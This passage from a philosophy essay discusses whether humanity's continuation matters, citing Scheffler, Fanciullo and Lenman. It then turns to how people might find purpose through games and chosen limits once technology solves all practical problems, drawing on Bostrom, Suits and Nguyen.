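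Scheffler himself thinks people need humanity to continue. He imagines someone who will live a normal lifespan but knows that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where people can no longer have children but nobody dies early. Scheffler conjectures that in either case many people would lose interest in what they are doing. Cancer research that needed another fifty years would seem pointless, and political reform or writing a history book might too. He concludes that people's projects depend more on strangers who don't yet exist than on their own survival.

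This is a conjecture about how people would react, and it is much more plausible for telic projects that need successors, like the cancer research, than for a dinner with friends. Susan Wolf objects that people facing the end could still find comforting one another worthwhile. She also asks why an end in fifty years should make a project pointless if an end in a billion years does not. For cancer research, the answer is that a cure found next century would still help many people if the end were a billion years away. It is less clear why the date matters for a poem that a few hundred people will read.

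Scheffler and others also defend reasons to continue that don't depend on anyone's present projects. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, discusses three such views:

- Johann Frick thinks humanity has value for its own sake, like a great work of art.
- Scheffler, in a book from 2018, thinks the value of humanity gives people reason to extend the chain of generations in conditions where they can flourish.
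- Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard think people who let humanity end would wrong earlier generations who made sacrifices for later ones.

Fanciullo objects that any extra value of this kind has to be weighed against the welfare of the people who keep humanity going. Suppose 499,960 future people have lives worth +1 and 500,040 have lives worth −1, for a total of −80. If humanity's existence is worth an extra 100, continuing is better than dying out, even though the lives are bad on balance. Defenders could say that the extra value counts only when total welfare is positive, but then a small improvement in one life could add 100 by making the total positive. Fanciullo finds both answers implausible and concludes that only the welfare of future lives gives people reason to prevent extinction. A defender might accept a small loss of welfare in exchange for humanity's survival, but would have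 to explain why the people with bad lives should bear that loss.

Whether humanity ends well would depend on more than when it ends. Suppose that in ten thousand years people have met every need they recognise, answered the questions they care most about, and freely decided to have no more children. Nobody dies early, and the last generation looks after itself with the help of machines. This ending would avoid the violence that makes most pictures of extinction terrible. James Lenman argued in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) that since humanity must end at some point, it is hard to say why a later end would be better from an impersonal point of view.

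Many philosophers still reject it. Those who value happy future lives see extinction as an enormous loss, and if Scheffler's conjecture is true, the last generation would suffer from having no successors. On Fischer's account of meaning, a person writes the story of their life by acting freely. But no individual or group writes the story of the human species, so nobody has the authority to declare it finished. And even if humanity completed a shared project, it would not need to die out, just as people start to use a cathedral once masons finish it.

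Completion therefore matters more to MacAskill's viatopia than to Kelly's protopia, the two main process views. Protopia is close to atelic, because it has no further destination and any year spent improving the world already counts as improving it. Viatopia is telic, because it is valuable mainly for what comes after it. A society that stayed in viatopia forever would not have achieved viatopia's main purpose.

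### Games, and purpose when machines can do everything

Technology might remove limits long before anyone has to decide about endings. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if advanced AI and other technologies had solved all practical problems. He thinks the difficulty goes beyond the loss of jobs. A drug could make exercise unnecessary, a machine could teach children better than their parents could, and a change to the brain could replace years of study. People could still exercise, teach their children and study, but they would no longer need to do so to get the results.

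The philosopher Bernard Suits had suggested an answer in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could get the ball into the hole fastest by carrying it there, but she accepts a rule against this because the rule makes golf possible. Suits imagined a utopia in which people could have anything they wanted instantly, and argued that they would spend their time playing games. Someone who liked carpentry could still build a house by hand, but only as a kind of game, because he could have had the house without building it.

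Suits was not sure that people could bear this. At the end of the book, his hero foresees that many would come to think life was not worth living unless they were doing something useful. Hurka, who raised the toothache example, thinks games are valuable because winning them is difficult, but that an equally difficult achievement is better if its goal, such as freeing a country, is good in itself. C. Thi Nguyen values games more highly in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He points out that people often adopt a goal for the sake of the struggle, and can care about it intensely for an evening before dropping it. John Danaher defends a utopia of games in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), partly because players can keep developing skills and friendships.

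Bostrom considers ways to give people stronger purposes. They could use technology to make themselves want a goal more, or they could give each other purposes. For example, if a man's sister will be happy only with a song he wrote without help, he has a reason to write it himself. Bostrom also expects some purposes to survive without these measures, such as honouring ancestors or keeping up a tradition in person.

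A limit can be both chosen and real. Suppose a climber owns a device that would catch her whenever she fell. With the device, the climb is still difficult but no longer dangerous. If she leaves it at home, the danger is real, although she chose it. She need not risk her life for the climb to be an achievement, because accepting the difficulty is enough. Chosen limits are therefore sufficient for skill, craft and sport, as long as people keep to the rules.

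Limits alone don't make a person needed. A surgeon who treats patients only because officials have hidden a better machine isn't really needed, and her patients' health suffers to give her a sense of purpose. No one should preserve disease or poverty to give other people something to do. If machines one day meet such needs better than people can, this source of meaning will shrink, and games won't fully replace it. But people may still need particular individuals, as when a child wants her own father at the school play even if another man would be a better father.

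People's ability to keep to limits they have chosen also depends on what others do. A shopkeeper who closes on Sundays, for example, may lose customers to shops that stay open. A society that wanted its members to be able to commit themselves would therefore sometimes have to let them give up an option and help them stick to that choice.
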